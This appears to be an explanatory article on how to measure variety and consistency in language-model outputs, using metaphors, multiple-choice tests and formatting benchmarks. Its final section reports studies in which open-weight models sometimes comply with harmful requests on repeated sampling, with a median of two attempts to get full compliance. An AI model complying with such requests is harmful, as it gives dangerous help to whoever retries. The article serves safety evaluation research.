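Suppose a chat model answers "Write a metaphor about time" ten times. Seven responses compare time to a river, two to a thief and one to a weaver, and no two have the same wording. A measure of exact wording would show no repetition, while a measure of ideas would count the seven river responses as the same. Other measures combine wording and ideas. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether the model looks repetitive.

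Three of the ten responses serve as examples below:

- "Time is a river that never stops."
- "Time flows past us like a river."
- "Time is a thief that never stops."

### Exact repetition and shared words

The simplest measure is the fraction of distinct texts, U / N, where U is the number of different texts and N is the number of samples. It is 10/10 = 1 for the metaphors. A very low value can reveal that someone accidentally left the random seed fixed, but a high value is almost no evidence that the responses contain different ideas.

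*Are LLMs reliable?* (2025), which examines clinical notes written by language models, counts pairs instead. Its consistency rate is the percentage of identical pairs among all pairs of notes generated from the same transcript:

CR = 100 × identical pairs / (N(N − 1) / 2)

The consistency rate can distinguish between pools of samples that have the same fraction of distinct texts. For example, ten samples could consist of five texts that appear twice each, or of one text that appears six times and four that appear once. The fraction is 0.5 for both pools, but the consistency rate is 11% for the first and 33% for the second.

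Word overlap gives partial credit. The Jaccard index divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The metaphors of time as a never-stopping river and as a never-stopping thief share six of eight words, so their index is 0.75. The two river metaphors share only three of eleven words ("time", "a" and "river"), so their index is 0.27. The index is therefore much higher for two different ideas than for two versions of the same idea.

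Self-BLEU has a similar weakness. BLEU, originally a measure for machine translation, checks what share of a text's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in a set of reference texts. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the text is too short. Self-BLEU scores each response against all the others in its pool and averages the scores:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, all responses except yᵢ)

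A high value means the responses reuse the same phrases. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word runs in the pool by the total number of such runs, so a high Distinct-n means less repetition. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, treat Distinct-n only as supporting evidence, because it measures surface variation and ignores the prompt.

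### Why embeddings mix topic with idea

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related content point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. If xᵢ is the vector of response i, scaled to length 1, the mean pairwise cosine of a pool is

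c̄ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ xᵢ · xⱼ, summed over all pairs with i < j

Embeddings can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. *TRIM* (2024) reports a small test in which a language model answered 20 knowledge questions ten times each at temperature 0. When the later answers were compared with the first, the average BLEU score was 0.77 and the average cosine similarity was 1.00. The content apparently stayed the same despite changes in wording, although the test doesn't show whether a wrong date in one answer would have lowered the cosine similarity.

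Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a similar length and tone, all of which can raise their cosine similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), using responses from 43 open-weight models. The median cosine was about 0.11 for pairs of responses to different prompts and 0.70 for pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. A cosine of 0.7 may therefore mean only that both responses are on topic.

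Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well the cosine predicts whether two responses share an idea. A pair that shares an idea has a higher cosine than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

If the cosine similarity for the ten metaphors were 0.85 between responses with the same idea and 0.70 between the others, the mean would be 0.77. The mean would be 0.85 if all ten responses used the river metaphor and 0.70 if every idea were different, so it can vary by only 0.15. A somewhat chattier style could shift the mean by a similar amount without changing any idea.

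Some papers report Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, which is the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs, including each response paired with itself. Q and c̄, the average cosine over pairs of different responses, can each be calculated from the other, since c̄ = 1 − Q × N / (N − 1), where N is the number of responses.

### Counting ideas

Labelling each response by its idea avoids the problem of responses sharing a topic. The Shannon entropy of the labels is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of responses with idea k.

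| Idea | Responses | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| thief | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| weaver | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The modal share, the fraction of responses with the most common idea, is 0.7. The effective number of ideas is exp(0.802), or about 2.2, so the responses are about as varied as if they were split evenly among slightly more than two ideas. The ten responses form 45 pairs, of which 22, or 49%, share an idea (21 pairs of rivers and one pair of thieves). This percentage is also the best estimate of how often two users who send this prompt would get the same metaphor.

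The effective number should be reported with the modal share because it doesn't show on its own whether one idea dominates. A pool of five river responses and five thief responses has an effective number of 2.0, close to the 2.2 above, but neither idea dominates.

Responses that list several ideas can distort the effective number. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 time metaphors from the 43 open-weight models, they counted every comparison in each response and obtained an effective number of 7.11. Most of this variety came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that answered with long brainstorming lists. Without its 50 responses, the effective number was 2.05. An experimenter should decide in advance whether to count only the main idea of each response, and record the number of ideas per response separately.

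Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the hand-made labels with automatic clusters. In the standard version, two responses join the same cluster if a second model judges that each follows logically from the other. The formula for H is then applied to the clusters, using either their shares of the pool or the probabilities the chat model gave to the responses. If the clusters matched the three ideas above, the semantic entropy of the pool would be 0.80 using shares. This approach suits factual answers better than metaphors. "Time flows past us like a river" does not strictly imply that time never stops, so the test could put the seven river responses into seven clusters.

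The choice of clustering method can matter more than any difference between models. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of 790 questions from the factual test TruthfulQA. All ten fell into one cluster for 40% of the questions when clustered with the Jaccard index on word pairs, and for 79% when clustered with embeddings. Two embedding models compared at the same similarity threshold gave 78% and 92%.

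Liu thinks the 40% probably understates the repetition. That may be right, since word overlap treats paraphrases as different. But embeddings can group contradictory answers that share a topic, so the 79% could be too high. Someone would have to read a sample of the clusters to find out.

Some researchers use semantic entropy as a warning sign of wrong answers, but it misses any wrong answer that the model gives every time, since the entropy is then zero.

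### Checking labels made by a language model

Reading thousands of responses takes people a long time, so researchers often have a language model label them. Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, a closed model that was not among those they tested, and described several checks.

Among the responses from open-weight models were 53 pairs of exact duplicates, and in 51 of them both copies received the same labels. In the other two pairs, the labels agreed on what the response compared time to but differed on what it said about time. This was an easy test, because the duplicates were short and nearly all of them mentioned only a river. In a harder test, a separate instance of a language model labelled 100 random responses without seeing the existing labels. For 96 of them, the main comparison it identified was among the original labels, after synonyms such as "tapestry" and "weaving"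 had been merged.

Both checks show that the labels are repeatable, but people might still disagree with them, since two language models can make the same mistake. A better check is to have two people independently label about 100 randomly chosen responses, without seeing the model's labels, and then compare all three sets.

Raw agreement can be misleading if one idea dominates. Two labellers who assigned labels at random, but used "river", "thief" and "weaver" 70, 20 and 10% of the time, would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

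κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement, kappa would be 0.78. Liu used a language model for a different task, judging whether answers were correct, and reports a kappa of only 0.49 against TruthfulQA's reference answers.

The labeller also needs a rule for how finely to divide ideas. Suppose four of the seven river metaphors are about time carrying people away and three are about no moment coming back. Treating these as two ideas lowers the modal share from 0.7 to 0.4 and raises the effective number from 2.2 to 3.6, although the texts are the same. The rule should therefore be written down before labelling starts and applied to every pool in the comparison.

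The order in which responses are read can also affect the labels. Schaeffer and colleagues' labeller went through the metaphors in batches, adding to a list of labels as it went, so an early mistake could influence every later batch. Repeating the labelling in a different order would show whether this happened. Responses that fit no label also belong in the report, because leaving them out can make a pool look more uniform than it is.

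### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings of a pool vary in. The calculation subtracts the average vector from each embedding and finds a set of perpendicular directions along which the remaining differences are uncorrelated. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and qᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ is its share of the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Effective rank uses the formula for the effective number of ideas, with directions in place of ideas. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction.

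Effective rank does not account for how far apart the responses are. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on twelve topics from 15 closed models, with 50 samples per model and topic. "Time" was the least varied topic by mean pairwise cosine within each model, but the second most varied by effective rank, because the small differences among its river metaphors pointed in many directions. Consistent with the cosine result, "time" was the second most concentrated topic by label.

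Effective rank can also rise without a clear gain in ideas. When the same 15 models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, their average effective rank rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. However, the share of responses that the labeller could not match to any common idea roughly doubled, and some of those may have contained rare new ideas.

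Wu and Farnia compute a related measure from a table K of similarities between all pairs of responses. Dividing K by N gives a matrix A, whose entropy is −Tr(A ln A). If K contains 1 for pairs with the same idea and 0 for all others, the exponential of this entropy is exactly the effective number of ideas, which is 2.2 for the ten metaphors. If K contains cosines instead, the result is closer to 1 because any two responses on the same topic have high similarity.

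### What depends on the size of the pool

A measure can differ between two pools just because one contains more samples. If a model uses the weaver in 10% of its responses, a pool of ten misses it 35% of the time, while a pool of 50 almost never does. Small pools therefore contain too few ideas and have too little entropy on average. A common approximation for the shortfall in entropy is (K − 1) / 2N, where K is the number of ideas and N is the number of samples. For a model whose ideas have true shares of 70, 20 and 10%, the effective number of ideas would average about 2.0 in pools of ten instead of the correct 2.2. Wu and Farnia find that their matrix-based entropy is also too low in small samples.

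The share of pairs with the same idea has no such bias, and neither does the mean pairwise cosine, provided that no response is paired with itself. On average, both measures give the same value with five samples as with fifty, although estimates from five are much noisier.

Most other measures do depend on pool size:

- The fraction of distinct texts falls as the pool grows, if the model ever repeats itself.
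- Self-BLEU tends to rise, because each response has more texts to match.
- The modal share can't be lower than 1/N, so it is at least 0.33 with three samples.
- Effective rank can't exceed N − 1.
- The share of questions with only one cluster falls. In Liu's data it was 46% with three samples and 40% with ten.
- The number of clusters usually rises. One algorithm found 42 clusters in all 2,150 of the open-weight metaphors but only 16 to 18 in subsets of 750, which also covered fewer models.

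The simplest solution is to compare pools of equal size. If one pool is larger, an experimenter can draw many random subsets from it, each the size of the smaller pool, and average the results.

### Length

The coefficient of variation is a simple measure of how much response lengths vary. It is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean, so a value of 0.2 means lengths typically differ from the mean by about 20%.

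Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025) provide the largest set of such measurements for open-weight models in *CASTILLO*. They drew ten responses per prompt from 13 chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from seven collections. The average coefficient of variation in response length ranged from 7 to 45%, depending on the model and the collection, and was particularly high for programming tasks. Each model ran with its own default sampling settings, so some of the differences between models may come from temperature. Hardware alone can also change response length, as the previous section described.

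Some responses got stuck in a loop or rambled until they reached the 15,000-token limit. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues found that in 956 of roughly 144,000 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the ten samples seemed to have failed this way. The smallest Llama model accounted for more than 40% of these combinations, while Ministral 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had none. Often only some of the ten samples were affected, so someone who drew only one could easily have missed the problem.

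One such response can dominate the coefficient of variation. For example, nine responses of 200 tokens and one of 15,000 give a value of about 2.8. The median and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the lengths) describe typical lengths better. Responses that hit the token limit need a separate count because their full length is unknown.

### Layout and required formats

For layout, an experimenter can record a few features of each response and then summarize them for the pool.

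| Feature | Record for each response | Summary for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| List or prose | which of the two makes up most of the text | modal share |
| Headings | number of headings | share of responses with any, and the range |
| Number of items | entries in the main list | share with the most common number |
| Section order | sequence of headings | share of section pairs in the same order |
| Opening words | first five words | modal share |
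| Required format | pass or fail | pass rate |

Software can count most of these from markdown, the plain-text marks that chat interfaces display as formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) counts bold text, italics, headings, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks, and finds that each model has its own typical mix. The paper uses these counts to compare different models, but they can also be used to compare repeated samples from one model.

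Agreement in section order is the share of section pairs that appear in the same order in both responses. If one response covers causes, symptoms and treatment, and another covers causes, treatment and symptoms, two of the three pairs are in the same order, so the agreement is 2/3. Sections that appear in only one response have no order to compare, so the Jaccard index of the two sets of headings should accompany this figure. Someone also has to decide whether headings such as "Causes" and "Why it happens" count as the same section.

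For finer detail, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, offer a catalogue of 66 layout features in eight categories, with criteria for deciding whether a response satisfies a requirement. Each instruction in their test contains three requirements, and a response passes only if it meets all of them:

pass rate = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ₁ × yᵢ₂ × yᵢ₃

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if response i meets requirement j and 0 otherwise. A model that met each requirement 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 66% of the time.

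Gao and colleagues vary the instructions instead of sampling one prompt repeatedly. They also measure whether a model can depart from its usual layout, which they judge from a single response to the same question without format instructions. That response is an unreliable guide if the model writes a list in, for example, six out of ten samples, because an instruction to avoid lists would count as a correction in some runs and as no change in others. Sampling several responses to each question without format instructions would solve this.

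When another program has to read the output, small differences in structure can matter more than large differences in wording. In *STED and Consistency Scoring*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) study JSON, a format that stores data as named fields. Their measure compares two outputs as trees of fields, ignoring field order and accepting near-synonyms such as "user_name" and "userName". It scored reordered outputs above 0.95 and outputs with changes that would break a program at 0.23 (the abstract says 0.0). BERTScore, an embedding-based measure, scored both kinds above 0.95.

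Wang and colleagues then ran six models ten times on each of 75 tasks at several temperatures, and all six became less consistent as the temperature rose. Llama-3.3-70B was the only open-weight model among them. Their final consistency score has a flaw, however. It depends on the standard deviation of the similarities, not on their average:

score = (1 / (1 + 2σ̂))²⁰

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation divided by its largest possible value. If all outputs differed from each other by the same amount, σ̂ would be zero and the score would be a perfect 1, however large the differences were. The paper also defines the plain average of the pairwise similarities, which avoids this problem and is the better choice.

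The measures for ideas also work for the structure of computer code. *SQLStructEval* (2026) had models write ten database queries for each question and grouped the queries by structure. On average, the most common structure accounted for 79% of the queries from GPT-4.1-mini and 65% of those from GPT-5-mini, both closed models. Queries that the software could not parse did not count as a structure, so several models averaged fewer than one structure per question, which could be mistaken for consistency. Any measure of structure should therefore be reported with the number of outputs that could not be parsed.

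### Repeated openings in SlopBench

Opening words are the only feature of layout and style with comparable figures for many current models. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) gave 18 models 112 writing tasks (emails, essays, workplace chats and social media posts) and drew up to ten samples per task. The benchmark's combined ranking does not measure consistency, because only one of its four scores, the one for openings, compares samples of the same prompt. The length score compares each response with the length the task asks for, and the scores for paragraph rhythm and stock phrases compare a model's writing with older human texts.

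For each model and task, Roongta and colleagues find the most common sequence of five opening words and its share of the samples. This is a modal share, which they average over the tasks to get p̄. Since even a model that never repeats an opening has a share of 1/N, they subtract this minimum and rescale the result:

T = 100 × (p̄ − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The score is 0 if no opening repeats and 100 if all samples of each task start the same way. Reversing the formula with N = 10 gives the average number of samples, out of ten, that begin with the most common opening.

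| Model | Weights | Score | Samples out of ten with the most common opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | open | 91.2 | 9.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | open | 50.0 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 32.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 24.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 72.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 65.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 38.0 | 4.4 |

Some of this repetition comes from greetings and headings. In 474 of the 536 combinations of model and email task, the most common opening was a greeting to the recipient named in the prompt, such as "hi carol thanks for reaching". Headings began 5.7% of all responses and took up some of the five opening words. When Roongta and colleagues removed greetings and headings and scored the responses again, every model's score fell by between 1.2 and 8.7 points, though Mistral Large still scored 90.0. Nine models changed position in the benchmark's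 overall ranking, eight of them by one place and Gemini 3.1 Pro by two. Greetings and headings therefore inflate the scores but explain little of the difference between models.

The prompt matters too. For one follow-up email, 78% of the 18 models used the same five-word opening, compared with a median of 20% across all tasks. Roongta and colleagues split the variance in repetition into a part due to the model (0.0229) and a part due to the task (0.0148), or 61% and 39% of the two together. These percentages leave out any variation specific to one model on one task, so they are not shares of all variation. A different set of tasks would also give a different split.

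The model's part includes the sampling settings. Each model ran with its provider's default settings, and the published data don't include the temperature. Mistral Large was accessed through a reseller, and a low default temperature there could explain some of the model's exceptional score. Running the downloaded weights at several known temperatures would test this.

Exact matching counts "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" as different openings, so the scores probably underestimate repetition.

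### Which measure answers which question

For open-ended prompts, the modal share and the share of pairs with the same idea are the most informative starting point, as long as a person has checked some of the labels. Embeddings are useful for sorting large pools quickly and finding responses worth reading. Other questions call for other measures:

| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
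| Does the model return exactly the same text? | share of identical pairs | one comma makes a text different |
| Does it reuse the same phrases? | Jaccard index, Self-BLEU | one changed word can be a new idea |
| Is one pool more varied overall than another? | mean pairwise cosine | only for the same prompt and embedding model |
| Does one idea, answer or layout dominate? | modal share | at least 1/N, so small pools look more uniform |
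| How many ideas compete? | effective number of ideas | needs equal pool sizes and one labelling rule |
| How often would two users get the same idea? | share of pairs with the same idea | noisy in small pools |
| Do factual answers agree in meaning? | semantic entropy | zero for a consistently wrong answer |
| In how many ways do the texts differ? | effective rank | ignores how large the differences are |
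| How predictable is the length? | median, interquartile range, coefficient of variation | count runaway responses separately |
| Do sections come in the same order? | share of section pairs in the same order | covers only sections that both responses contain |
| Can a program read every response? | pass rate for the required format | include unreadable outputs as failures |

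## How often answers and refusals change

Changes are easiest to count on multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models answer the same questions ten times at each of three temperatures. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. Their article, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, is the conference version of *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*.

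### The same multiple-choice question ten times

Pinhanez and colleagues count a question as consistent if the model picks the same letter at least nine times out of ten. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of MMLU-Redux questions that were consistent, and the second is the percentage of those that the model got right.

| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 53 / 81 | 25 / 93 | 11 / 94 |
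| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79 / 73 | 62 / 80 | 50 / 86 |
| Granite 3.1 8B, base | 63 / 71 | 28 / 84 | 11 / 90 |
| Granite 3.1 8B Instruct | 78 / 73 | 57 / 81 | 44 / 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 / 81 | 96 / 82 | 94 / 83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96 / 84 | 91 / 87 | 87 / 88 |

The small chat models repeated their answers on nearly 80% of questions at temperature 0.3 but on only about half at 1.0. Base models of the same size dropped to 11%, while the two largest models stayed at or above 87%. Pinhanez and colleagues tested only three models above 50 billion parameters and caution that larger models may have seen more of the test questions during training.

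Accuracy on the consistently answered questions rises with temperature because fewer questions are answered consistently. At temperature 1.0, only a high-probability answer comes up nine times out of ten, and on general knowledge questions such answers are usually right. The models themselves don't improve, and the Llama base model's overall accuracy fell from 59.0% at temperature 0.3 to 42.8% at 1.0.

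On MedQA, consistency was a much weaker sign of accuracy. Mistral 7B Instruct repeated its answer on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3, but only 29% of those answers were right. BioMistral, a version fine-tuned on medical texts, was consistent on 75% of questions and right on 34% of those. MedLlama3, another medical model, was consistent on 96% and right on 75% of those, compared with 72% and 53% for the Llama 3 base model it came from.

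Some outputs counted as consistent answers may not be answers. The original Llama 7B was consistent on 20% of MedQA questions at temperature 0.3 but answered none of those correctly, though blind guessing would get about a fifth right. The scoring software may have treated unreadable outputs as a repeated wrong answer.

The nine-out-of-ten rule is also more lenient than it looks. Pinhanez and colleagues equate it with a success rate of 99%, but a model that picks the same letter 90% of the time on each question would count as consistent on 74% of questions, and one that does so 80% of the time would still count as consistent on 38%. A model can also meet the rule when one of its ten runs fails. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was consistent on 98 to 99% of MMLU-Redux questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points between runs, compared with less than one point for every other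 model. A single badly failed run could explain both results.

### Majority voting

If a model's answers vary, a user can draw several samples and keep the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote over three samples is right 65% of the time, and a vote over eleven is right 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35% and 25% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

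Voting therefore helps most when a model's wrong answers vary between samples. In the MMLU-Redux results at temperature 1.0, voting would raise the accuracy of the Llama 3 8B base model from 43% to 57%, if ties that include the right answer count as right. Llama 3.3 70B would stay at about 80%. It gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten on 16% of the questions, and those questions account for most of its errors.

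On difficult tests, voting among repeated samples can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions and still raise average accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) drew 64 samples at temperature 0.7 for each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting over all 64 samples, rather than using just one, reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

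The two results are compatible because these models get most of the questions wrong. If the right answer appears in 20% of samples, voting lowers the chance of getting it towards zero, a loss of 20 points. If it appears in 50% and the other samples are split among several wrong answers, voting raises the chance towards 100%, and a few gains of that size can outweigh many smaller losses.

Agreement among the samples was a poor predictor of which questions would benefit. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

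Agreement between samples may be even weaker evidence of correctness in reasoning models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. Each model answered every problem in five tests eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were identical more often with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the share of identical pairs rose from 65% to 77%.

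The two modes fail on different problems, which could have distorted the comparison. But the result held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out on the mathematics test MATH-500, where voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried seven methods of giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident, but none reliably beat a plain vote.

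### Facts and explanations from one document

When a model repeatedly extracts information from the same document, its answers agree more on facts than on explanations. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) gave the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 the same research paper eight times, each in a new conversation. The prompt contained 44 questions about the use of data in the paper's simulation.

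| Type of question | Mean pairwise cosine |
|---|---|
| Factual (the publication reference) | 0.921 |
| Descriptive (such as which data the authors used) | 0.750 |
| Evaluative (how good the reporting is) | 0.586 |
| Explanatory (why the authors made a choice) | 0.551 |

The two questions with the least consistent answers were about why something was absent or unused. Papers often contain little information about such decisions, so the model may have had to guess.

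The evidence for this pattern is limited. Only one question was purely factual, and Siebers and Frantz used DeepSeek's chat interface, where they did not control the sampling settings. They also note that the cosine measures only overlap in topic. An explanation can take many more forms than a reference, so its cosine would probably be lower even if every run gave the same reason. When they compared four models with each other, descriptive answers again scored higher than explanatory ones (0.666 versus 0.474), so the gap seems to come from the type of question or the measure rather than from DeepSeek in particular.

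### Refusals across temperatures and seeds

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026, October version) tested whether chat models consistently refuse or comply when they receive the same harmful request repeatedly. Larsen sent 876 prompts from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt was run at four temperatures with five random seeds, which gave 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

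The table shows the flip rate, the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The last column is higher partly because a label has more chances to change across 20 responses than across the five at each temperature. Temperature had the largest effect on Llama, whose flip rate more than quadrupled between 0 and 1.0. Qwen 3's flip rate barely changed above 0.3. Some labels changed even under greedy decoding, where rounding differences can alter the text.

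A single deviating response counts as a flip, so Larsen also measures the size of the majority with the Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of a prompt's labels that match the most common one. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts had an SSI below 0.8, depending on the model, so most flips were occasional departures from a clear majority.

The unstable prompts were mainly requests for copyrighted text rather than for dangerous instructions. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 copyright requests, 89% of which (about 100) had an SSI below 0.8. The share was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm. These results appear to refer to Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, which rated 14.3% of all prompts, or about 125, as unstable. That total doesn't quite match the category figures, since copyright, hacking and misinformation alone add up to about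 132 unstable prompts, but copyright requests are the majority either way.

Larsen also finds that prompts with more compliance are less stable and concludes that models are inconsistent on borderline requests. Some of this correlation is automatic. Since the models refuse most prompts every time, a prompt that gets any compliance is likely to get some refusals too.

### What the 92.5% agreement means

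For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen reports that a single response has the same label as the majority of the 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. The paper calls the majority label the "ground truth" and estimates the agreement by simulation, but the figure follows directly from the SSI. If 15 of the 20 responses to a prompt are refusals, a response picked at random from the 20 matches the majority with a probability of 15/20, which is the SSI of that prompt. Averaging over all P prompts gives

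expected agreement = (1/P) Σₚ SSI(p)

The 92.5% is therefore the mean SSI under the Llama judge, not new evidence that single responses are unreliable. Under the Claude judge, the same formula gives agreement of 96.5% for Gemma, 94.4% for Llama and 93.8% for each of the two Qwen models. Changing only the judge moves the figure for Llama by about two points.

These percentages somewhat overestimate how often a new response would match the model's usual decision, because each response is counted in the majority it is compared with. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time and otherwise complies, the true modal share is 50%, but the average measured share is 59% in pools of 20 responses and 69% in pools of five. The overestimate is therefore larger for Larsen's results at fixed temperatures, which use only five responses each. Agreement in those results was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1%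 at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0.

Copyright requests also pull the average down. Their mean SSI was 0.568, so they would account for about three quarters of the responses that differ from the majority in the 92.5% agreement rate. On the remaining prompts, a single response would match the majority about 97 or 98% of the time. The overall rate of one unrepresentative label in 13 is therefore probably too high for other kinds of harmful requests.

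Agreement with the majority does not mean that the decision was right. If a model helps with a dangerous request in 19 of 20 responses, the one refusal counts as the mismatch.

### Changes in the response and changes in the judge's label

A label can change because the model made a different decision or because the judge labeled a similar response differently. Larsen had both judges label the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses, compared with about 71% expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.62.

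In most disagreements, the Llama judge labeled a response a refusal and Claude labeled it partial or full compliance. This happened in 2,520 cases, and the reverse in 203. The judges evidently use different thresholds for refusal. A judge's threshold affects which differences between responses count as flips, but a fixed threshold can't make a judge give the same text two different labels.

To measure how often the judge, Claude, labels identical responses differently, Larsen looked at prompts whose five greedy responses matched character for character. Any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Claude gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Larsen concludes that the judge caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If Claude were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, the judge alone would produce about 51 flips. Nine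 cases are too few for a precise estimate, but judge noise could plausibly explain more than half of Qwen 2.5's flips.

The two models also differ at higher temperatures. Across all temperatures, Claude labeled the two responses differently in 0.44% of identical Llama pairs and 3.61% of identical Qwen 2.5 pairs. If these errors were spread evenly over all prompts, they would cause flips for about 4% of prompts for Llama and 31% for Qwen 2.5 over 20 responses. The observed flip rates were 27.3% and 26.3%. The 31% estimate is too high, probably because the errors are concentrated on ambiguous responses and so cause fewer flips. Still, most of Llama's flips seem to reflect real changes in the text, while the share for Qwen 2.5 is uncertain.

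Running Claude at its default temperature of 1.0 was one avoidable source of noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the same judge was consistent 86% of the time at this temperature, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

Tests with identical texts miss a second kind of noise, which comes from changes in wording. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges often change their verdict when a response is paraphrased or translated without changing its meaning. Repeated refusals are often paraphrases of each other, so a judge could label one as a refusal and another as partial compliance even though the model refused both times.

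In another check, Larsen counted only responses that both judges labeled the same way, and the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the drop as judge noise, since this filter may also remove real variation. The filter also leaves fewer responses per prompt, and so fewer chances for a flip.

Counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the four models' average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, meaning that about one prompt in nine received full compliance in some responses but not in others. A model fully complied at least once in 13% of all combinations of model and prompt, and in those cases the median expected number of attempts to get full compliance was two.

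Anyone repeating such a study could remove some of the noise by running the judge with greedy decoding and labelling each distinct text only once. They could then measure the remaining noise by having the judge label paraphrases of the same refusal.

### Larger and newer models

Larsen's models have at most 12 billion parameters, and there is less evidence on larger ones. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 safety prompts, up to 100 times each, to three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N) and the closed GPT-4o. Some prompts led to both refusals and compliance even at temperature 0. Broadwater does not report how many prompts this affected in each model or estimate how much of this variation came from the judge.

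Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) included much larger open-weight models in *RefusalBench*. In one part of the study, they sent each model 15 clearly harmful biology requests, five times each, at temperature 0.7. A simple program searched each response for refusal phrases, so identical texts always received the same label. Out of 75 responses per model, it counted 75 refusals from Kimi K2.6, 54 from MiniMax M2.7, 36 from Qwen3 Next 80B and 11 from DeepSeek R1.

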